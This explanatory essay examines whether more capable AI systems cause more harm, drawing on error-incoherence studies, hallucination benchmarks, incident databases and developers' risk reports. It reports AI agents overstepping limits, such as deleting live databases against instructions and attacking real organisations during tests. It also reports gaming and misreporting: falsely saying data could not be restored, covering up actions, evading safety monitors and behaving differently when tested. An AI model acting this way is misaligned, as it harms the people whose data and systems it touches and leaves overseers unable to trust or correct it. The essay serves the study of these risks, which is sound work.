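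To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists. Some drew up lists with 60 entries in total, covering animals and other organisms, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five then ranked the entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains what they do. Nobody was told the theory. Within each broad group, entries ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence.

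These were opinions from a small group of the researcher's acquaintances. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question differently from one another. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may see less coherence in intelligent creatures because those creatures' actions are harder to understand, in which case a crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone.

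Even if the ranking is right, it may not be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein concedes that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the share that it uses coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that uses half of them coherently therefore has 50 effective units, while one with 10 units that uses 90 percent of them coherently has 9, even though the first agent is much less coherent.

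A reply in the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes a similar objection. The essay's optimism seems to depend on the premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Humans are a clear counterexample, because they came out as less coherent than simpler animals and yet have driven many species to extinction, often without wanting to.

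### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the paper's authors. They give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the part that repeats, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes from one run to the next. Error-incoherence is the share that varies:

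error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

Hägele and colleagues evaluated computer programs with automated tests that each version of a program either passes or fails. Suppose a model writes the same program 30 times and there is one test. If q is the share of versions that pass, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q).

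| Versions that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

With a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a better model will always look more incoherent. With many tests, error-incoherence depends on how the failures are spread across them. Suppose one model always fails the same tenth of the tests, and another fails each test one time in ten. Both have an error of 0.10, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has one of 90 percent.

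Anyone using the second model can run it again and will probably get a working program, whereas the first model will fail in the same place every time.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of Chinese models, which come in several sizes. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

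They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples and ran each three times. They also asked the leading models to give a probability for every option, because a model that gave two answers similar probabilities might otherwise have picked one at random and looked more erratic than it was.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions that the models spent longer reasoning about. It was also higher in software repairs that took more actions. In almost every run of one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

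However, questions that take longer are usually harder, and the models were less accurate on them, so the trend could come from difficulty instead of length. To separate the two, Hägele and colleagues divided all the answers to one question at the median length, which kept difficulty the same in both halves. Average accuracy was also about the same, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer answers.

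This is a good check, but it shows only that long reasoning and inconsistent errors go together on the same question, not that one causes the other. Some questions have one obvious answer that takes a few lines to justify and several less obvious ones that take a page. The long answers to such a question would vary more even if length had no effect on the model.

But when Hägele and colleagues deliberately let the models reason for longer by raising the limit on reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that models with a higher limit are better at going back and correcting mistakes. So a long chain of reasoning may often be a sign that the question is hard for the model, and cutting it short might not help.

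Averaging several answers helped much more. In a test with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, averaging them in groups of up to 32 made the variance inversely proportional to the group size and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is harder with actions, because an agent usually cannot undo what it has done and try again.

### Size has mixed effects

Bigger models made fewer errors, but the mix of errors changed in different ways.

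| Experiment | Error-incoherence as models get larger |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 on the easiest general-knowledge questions | Falls |
| Qwen3 on the hardest general-knowledge questions | Stays level or rises, with a noisy trend |
| Google's Gemma 3 on the hardest general-knowledge questions | Rises slightly |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimisation algorithm | Rises |

For the last experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained their own models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models had less of both kinds of error, bias and variance, but bias fell faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

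The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes what this result implies about misalignment. It argues that a small model that stops in the wrong place has a large bias because it lacks the ability to do better, not because it is aiming for that place. Bias in this experiment therefore measures a lack of skill, and a fall in bias does not show that larger models acquire better aims.

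The post also criticizes the paper's emphasis. The abstract stresses that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but the post finds that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. As Gemma 3 models got larger, for instance, error-incoherence fell in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only in the hardest. In the revised blog post about their paper, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and coherence inconsistent. They treat the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding, and their data support placing more confidence in it than in the effect of size.

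Wording caused part of the dispute. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", which sounds like confusion or a lack of purpose. In a reply to the LessWrong post, one of the researchers admitted that the name had caused a lot of confusion and some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The measure covers only whether a model's mistakes repeat, so a model could achieve a goal very consistently and still score high because its few failures differ from one another.

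### What the ratio leaves out

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much harm a model does. Suppose model A has an error of 0.30, of which 0.09 is variance, and model B has an error of 0.05, of which 0.04 is variance.

| | Error | Variance | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 80% |

B is much more incoherent than A, but it has less than half of A's variance and about one-twentieth of A's squared bias. Someone who heard only that B was the "hotter mess" might choose the wrong model.

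The ratio is more useful for deciding how to reduce the errors that remain. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to a quarter. This lowers B's error by 60 percent, from 0.05 to 0.02, but lowers A's only from 0.30 to about 0.23, so A needs better training instead.

Like the expert crane operator, B may do more total harm than A despite its low error if people trust it with more tasks or more important ones.

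Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the reactor melts down. The meltdown would be just as bad for people living nearby as one the AI had consistently planned. The distinction between random lapses and consistent errors matters more to a regulator, who could require backup systems to protect against random lapses. Backups that use the same model would not protect against an error that all the copies make at once.

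The LessWrong post also objects that the paper more or less assumes away deliberate deception. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and pursued another goal the rest of the time, would show almost no bias in the test. Its few errors would be random slips, so it would look incoherent and fairly harmless. If it acted on its real goal during the test, the method would count the result as bias, but a competent deceiver would avoid doing that. To find such a model, researchers would need to look for signs that it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

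The method also requires a known right answer, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. For safety questions without fixed options, they could measure only how much the answers varied in wording and content. That variation isn't necessarily error, because two different answers may both be acceptable.

Reward misspecification is the most serious gap, because the paper's own reasoning about it counts against the hot mess theory. Hägele and colleagues distinguish bias from failing to learn the training goal from bias caused by training on the wrong goal. They believe their tasks contained little of the second kind. They worry that with a badly chosen goal, the second kind would come to dominate as capability grows, because more capable models reduce variance and the first kind of bias towards zero.

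Model B's squared bias of 0.01 could all come from a flawed reward. If a more capable successor had the same bias but cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.001, its total error would be 0.011 and its error-incoherence would fall from 80 to 9 percent. Nearly all the remaining error would then come from consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Pan and colleagues saw something similar in their traffic simulation, except that their more capable agents also did worse in absolute terms.

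The experiments therefore show only that when 2025 models failed at long, well-defined tasks they had been trained to do properly, their failures were often inconsistent. We cannot infer from this how a much more capable model would fail, particularly if its developer had rewarded the wrong thing.

### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI models know the limits of their own knowledge, which is one part of understanding. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

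On an ordinary test, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so a model might as well guess. The score on this test is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) also reports how often a model guesses when it does not know. The company calls this the "hallucination rate" and calculates it by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

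Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79 percent, and had a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12 percent. It therefore guessed on about 57 percent of the 21 percent of questions it did not get right.

| Model | Standing | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | First in the company's overall index | About 57% |
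| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second in the overall index | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 points in the overall index | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 points in the overall index | 4% at medium effort, 11% at high effort |
| LFM3-1.7B | A very small model | 8% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the overall standings and Astra's guessing rate. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the guessing rate for Opus 5.5 and the higher rate for Carbon.

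Carbon and Opus 5.5 are almost equally capable on the overall index, but Opus guesses several times as often. Capability alone therefore does not determine how well a model recognises what it does not know. The same pattern appeared in April, when GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded until then but guessed more often than other leading models.

Very small models can do well on this measure because they rarely commit to an answer. On an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1 percent. It resembles Hammerstein's stupid and lazy officer, who does little damage because he rarely acts. A user who needs answers would still prefer Fable, since about 87 percent of its answers are right, but would have to work out which ones are wrong.

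Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. At maximum effort, the guessing rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If both models had known the answers to 60 percent of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol would have given about 37 wrong answers per hundred questions and GPT-6 Astra about 20.

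The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, went back up to 59 percent. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy. Still, there is no sign of steady improvement as models become more capable.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

A model may also fail on things it usually gets right. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, tested this with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try.

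Kelly and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants. The best five models averaged 86 percent. The score would have stayed at about 97 percent if their mistakes had all been on the same few questions, but they made mistakes on about 14 percent of the questions. If the variants were about as hard as the originals, the models got those questions right roughly four times in five.

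Most of these errors vary, in the sense that Hägele and colleagues measured, so the result fits their finding that better models still fail inconsistently. It also fits the simple table of pass rates, in which any model that is nearly always right has mostly inconsistent errors, so the hot mess theory is not needed to explain it.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with those errors than with text. Better reasoning may therefore do little for a user whose work depends on images.

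Small error rates can add up over a long task. If a model had a 97 percent chance of getting each step right, it would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra never failed in the UK AI Security Institute's long simulated cyberattacks, so it must have corrected many of its mistakes or found another route. A model can recover this way in a simulated network, where a failed attempt does little harm, but it cannot undo a step such as sending money to the wrong account.

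## AI systems in use: incident records and risk reports

Evidence about what goes wrong when people use AI systems for real work comes from two sources. Journalists and volunteers collect incidents that have already happened. Many of these involve fairly simple systems, and the records make unreliable systems look like a large part of the problem. Developers of the most advanced models publish reports on harms that have not happened yet, and these are mostly about very capable systems.

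### Six ways for AI to do harm

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses since November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the database to identify six ways AI causes harm. Hoffmann derived them from more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

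The first two examples in the table are Hoffmann's, and the others are well-known cases from the news.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps turn photographs of real women and girls into fake nudes |
| Misuse | A user does harm with the system against the developer's wishes | Users of the forum 4chan imitate celebrities' voices in hateful recordings |
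| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | In July 2025 a hacker slips instructions to delete users' files into Amazon's coding assistant, apparently without effect |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | Face recognition software picks the wrong man, and Detroit police arrest him in January 2020 |
| Failure of human oversight | The person supervising the system does not catch a problem | The safety driver of an Uber test car looks at a phone, and the car kills a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 |
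| Integration harm | The system works, but does harm in the place where people use it | Navigation apps send commuters through the side streets of Leonia, New Jersey |

Hoffmann classes the first three mechanisms as intentional and the other three as unintentional, but admits that many cases fall in between, such as when a developer ignores harm that they could easily have foreseen. Outsiders rarely know what a developer was thinking, so Hoffmann treats unclear cases as unintentional. The unintentional group therefore probably includes some harm that somebody foresaw and accepted, like the drowning of Hawking's ants.

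Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. Many incidents involve systems that do a single job, so Hoffmann criticises policies that use computing power to predict which systems will be dangerous.

The database supports the claim that rules covering only the most powerful models would miss many of the harms on record, but it cannot show how capability affects risk, because it does not record how many systems of each kind are in use. The counts of pilots' accidents also lack a denominator. A count of incidents also gives a wrongful arrest the same weight as a death.

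### Systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that public debate about AI too often assumes the technology works. They say critics should ask whether a system does what the seller claims before asking whether it is fair or its purpose is good.

One example is MIDAS, software that Michigan began using in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people. The state could demand penalties of four times the disputed amount and take the money from people's wages. One man, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. When the state later reviewed the cases that MIDAS had decided without human help, it found that 93 percent of the decisions were wrong.

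Raji and colleagues divide such failures into four groups. Some systems are given impossible tasks, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Some have faults in their design or construction. Others do well in tests but break down in real conditions. And some sellers exaggerate or invent what their products can do. Raji and colleagues want governments to treat these products like other faulty goods, under consumer protection and product liability law.

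MIDAS could do very little by itself. It ruined people because a state government acted on its output thousands of times without checking it. A system with almost no capability can therefore do great harm if a powerful institution trusts it. Either better software or clerks who read the files would have prevented most of this harm.

Most of the cases that Raji and colleagues discuss predate today's language models, which work far better than MIDAS did. But a system that usually works may be more dangerous in one respect, because people give it access to things they would never trust to one that usually fails.

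### Coding agents that deleted data

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software for its user. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

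The same month, a product manager called Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. Each file it moved overwrote the one before, so only the last one remained.

In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the small software company PocketOS, reported that an AI coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. The hosting company later recovered the data.

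Gupta's agent made a beginner's mistake that a simple check for the folder would have prevented. Crane's agent was more resourceful. A weaker program would probably have stopped at the login problem and waited for help, but this one found something else to try and had enough access to do it. Both resemble the half-skilled agents in the simple models, which are given serious work before they are reliable enough for it.

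Three stories cannot show how often this happens. Nobody publishes the number of sessions in which a coding agent moved files or changed a database without trouble, so we can't compare the agents' failure rate with that of human programmers, who also delete databases by mistake.

### What gets into the record

Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists and reflects their preferences. It probably contains too many striking cases, such as the misuse of image generators, and too few integration harms. It leaves out harms that don't occur as a single event, such as students learning less because they rely on AI.

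Uneven news coverage can badly distort comparisons between types of incident in a database built from news reports. Suppose that 100,000 people each lose an afternoon's work to a faulty AI agent, and one case in 10,000 reaches a newspaper. Suppose also that criminals carry out 20 spectacular attacks with AI, and half of them reach a newspaper. The database will contain ten cases of each, although the faults were 5,000 times as common.

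The record also depends on whether victims speak up. Lemkin and Crane told the public what had happened, but a bank that lost data in the same way might prefer to keep quiet. By October, the database had gained 279 incidents in 2025, nearly a quarter of its total. More people were using AI, and journalists were paying more attention to it, so this growth does not show that the systems had become more dangerous.

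Some entries do not involve an accident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), records that Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models. A company that discloses risks will therefore look worse in such a list than one that does not.

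### The careful guide

In its reports, Anthropic makes the opposite case from Raji and colleagues, that a system can become more dangerous because it works better. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, who could use it to defend software. In the system card, Anthropic says the model is its best aligned by essentially every available measure, but probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models.

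Anthropic explains how both can be true by comparing two mountaineering guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because climbers hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide's skill takes them to more remote and dangerous parts of the mountain.

Anthropic gives three reasons why this applies to AI models. A more capable model can do greater harm when it fails, it may use methods that people find harder to understand and check, and people give it more autonomy. More autonomy increases exposure, and greater harm per failure increases severity. As with the expert crane operator, harm rises when exposure times severity grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

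The crane example leaves out the effect of weaker oversight, which lets through failures that supervisors would otherwise stop before they did harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card, separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose an old model makes one serious attempt in 100,000 tasks, and monitors stop 99 percent of these attempts. A new model makes half as many attempts, but monitors stop only 95 percent of them. Successful attempts per task are then 2.5 times as common, even though the new model is better aligned.

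The card contains some evidence that the model was more careful. In Anthropic's tests, people who tried to misuse it succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model. That is a large improvement, but it mainly concerns harmful requests from users, not what the model does without being asked.

Anthropic also counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In the most serious ones, the model took drastic steps to finish a task, such as working around restrictions, and in rare cases it covered up what it had done. Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals of its own.

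Few of the incidents involved the final version, which is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how much people used each version. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out. If the final version had been in use for only one of those weeks, we would expect it to account for about a sixth of the incidents even if it were no safer.

The guide comparison also shows that extra scope can outweigh extra care, but gives no evidence that it did. It leaves out that a client could hire the seasoned guide for an easy route and be safer than with the novice. Similarly, developers and customers decide how much autonomy to give a model, and Anthropic reduced the danger from Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it.

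### Attacks on real computers

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

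All four incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, for which Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. The table follows Anthropic's later assessment.

| Model | What it did | How it saw the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
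| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real | Checked whether the internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

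To find out why the models did this, Anthropic restarted them from different points in the record and changed the evidence they saw. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

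The attack by Opus 4.7 was mostly an error, because more understanding would probably have prevented it. Mythos 5's case was closer to the dam builder's, because it kept going when there was good reason to expect damage.

However, Mythos 5 was able to understand its situation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model apparently judged the evidence worse when a correct judgement would have meant giving up the task. More knowledge alone would not fix this, just as it did not correct the judgement of the manufacturers of leaded petrol.

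The internal research model stopped the attack in the original run but continued it in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck rather than because it was more responsible.

Anthropic considers the incidents serious but limited. Each model worked alone, pursued only its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. The company doubts that such behaviour would arise in ordinary use, where users do not ask for a cyberattack and the safeguards are on. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so this can happen even without a mistaken connection.

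### A changing explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that the company had written to Congress in similar terms and later walked the letter back. In September Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now blames two kinds of misalignment (biased reasoning and recklessness) as well as the faulty set-up.

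The first official explanation was incomplete, as at Chernobyl, but here the revision shifted some of the blame from the agent's surroundings to the agent itself. Anyone who classified the incidents in July would have attributed them to human error.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that training was part of the cause. Models train on many tasks, some of which reward cheating or cannot be solved honestly. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of its training environments.

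To see what flawed tasks do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 training environments that had rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get round safety monitors. None of Anthropic's ordinary models behaved as badly in the same simulations. This is good evidence that flawed rewards can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for that model's biased reasoning.

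The investigation also supports the claim that capable models are harder to oversee. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and they accepted that description. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

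### From "very low" to "low"

Since 2025 Anthropic has published ratings of the risk that its models, acting against the company's wishes, will contribute to a catastrophe.

| Date of report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
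| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the first of these ratings. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised the August rating because of the recent cybersecurity incidents.

The risk ratings in the table rise with capability, but at least part of the change from "very low" to "low" reflects what Anthropic learned about its models rather than changes in the models themselves. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low in February without knowing about the incident.

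The ratings also cover slightly different things. Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the threat in the February report, but excluded honest mistakes in the April update. Because the ratings are words, not numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or 20 times as much.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends heavily on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round oversight without leaving evidence. Finding no sign of secret plans is good evidence that there are none if the models lack this ability, but weak evidence if they have it. The report lists as a limitation that the models may be better at evading oversight than Anthropic believes.

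In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) worried that models may detect when they are being tested, which would make their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

### What outside reviewers found

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August rating. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

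If they are right, the main protection against catastrophe is that current models cannot yet cause one. That protection will disappear as models improve, and the risk will rise unless another replaces it. The reviewers' agreement that the risk is "low" is therefore reassuring about the summer of 2026, but much less so about the next few years.

In June, before the incidents came to light, METR had measured some of these limits by testing Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research problem it made poor choices about what to measure. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities,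 and METR wanted more time and information before giving a confident answer.

Outside reviewers depend on what a developer lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

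### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal mentioned deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

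The comparison to a careful guide does not fit this case, because the model's conduct was a problem, not just its larger scope. It does not fit Mythos 5 well either, because that model did unusually badly compared with Anthropic's other models in the company's tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. A skilled guide can also be reckless, and failures then become both more frequent and more severe.

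A model that its developer shelves will probably never appear in an incident database, however dangerous it might have been. If developers hold back the models that worry them most, capable models will look safer in records of public use than they would be if developers released them all. The records are still a fair guide to the harm people actually suffered.

### Can alignment keep up?

Alignment could in principle improve fast enough to reduce total harm even as AI agents take on more tasks with higher stakes. Suppose that each year people give agents four times as many tasks and the average failure does one and a half times as much damage. To keep total harm constant, developers would have to cut the failure rate to a sixth of the previous year's. If each new model fails half as often as the last, two releases a year would cut the rate to a quarter, and harm would rise by half. Three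 releases a year would cut it to an eighth, and harm would fall by a quarter.

Some of the evidence is hopeful. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also generally declined across the company's released models, and more alignment training reduced it further in an experiment.

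These are improvements in a situation that Anthropic already knew about. Its tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this way, partly because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution. Developers can train and test models for failures they have already seen, but a more capable model may get into situations that nobody has thought to test.

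The 30 percent figure is also hard to interpret. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might persuade themselves that it is a simulation too, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

In its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI helps with the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. AI may also speed up alignment research, but even if it speeds up alignment and capability research equally, developers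 have less time to learn from each model before the next one arrives.

### Records that could settle it

To tell whether alignment is keeping up, investigators would need to know how many tasks each model did, what kind they were and how much access it had. The following invented figures show why.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 10 incidents in 1 million | 4 incidents in 1 million |
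| Tasks with access to live systems | 10 incidents in 100,000 | 80 incidents in 2 million |
| All tasks | 20 incidents in 1.1 million | 84 incidents in 3 million |

The newer model is two and a half times as safe on both kinds of task. Yet it has about four times as many incidents, and about one and a half times as many per task, because people trust it with more dangerous work. A reader would need both the totals and the rates for each kind of task to see that total harm had gone up without alignment getting worse. The guide comparison predicts this pattern, but no developer has published figures detailed enough to check for it.

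Investigators would also have to search equally hard for every model's failures, because a more thorough search finds more. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It later scanned about 481 million records from testing, training and other internal use. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and Anthropic found no other case as severe as the four already known. That is reassuring about this kind of incident, but the scan would not have found harm that did not involve the internet.

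Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million records scanned would not give a useful failure rate either, because in most of those records the model probably had no chance to attack anyone. A better denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the model had internet access by mistake and a reason to use it.

Incident records should also include attempts that monitors stopped. If a company improves its monitors but records only completed attacks, it may conclude that its models have become better aligned even though they attempt attacks just as often. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Regular assessments like this, with the same definitions at each company, would make the companies easier to compare without rewarding those that put the least effort into finding problems.

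We could learn little about the risk of catastrophe from even excellent records. A record of a million high-stakes tasks without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a true rate of about three in a million. At that rate, the next 100 million tasks would produce about 300 catastrophes.
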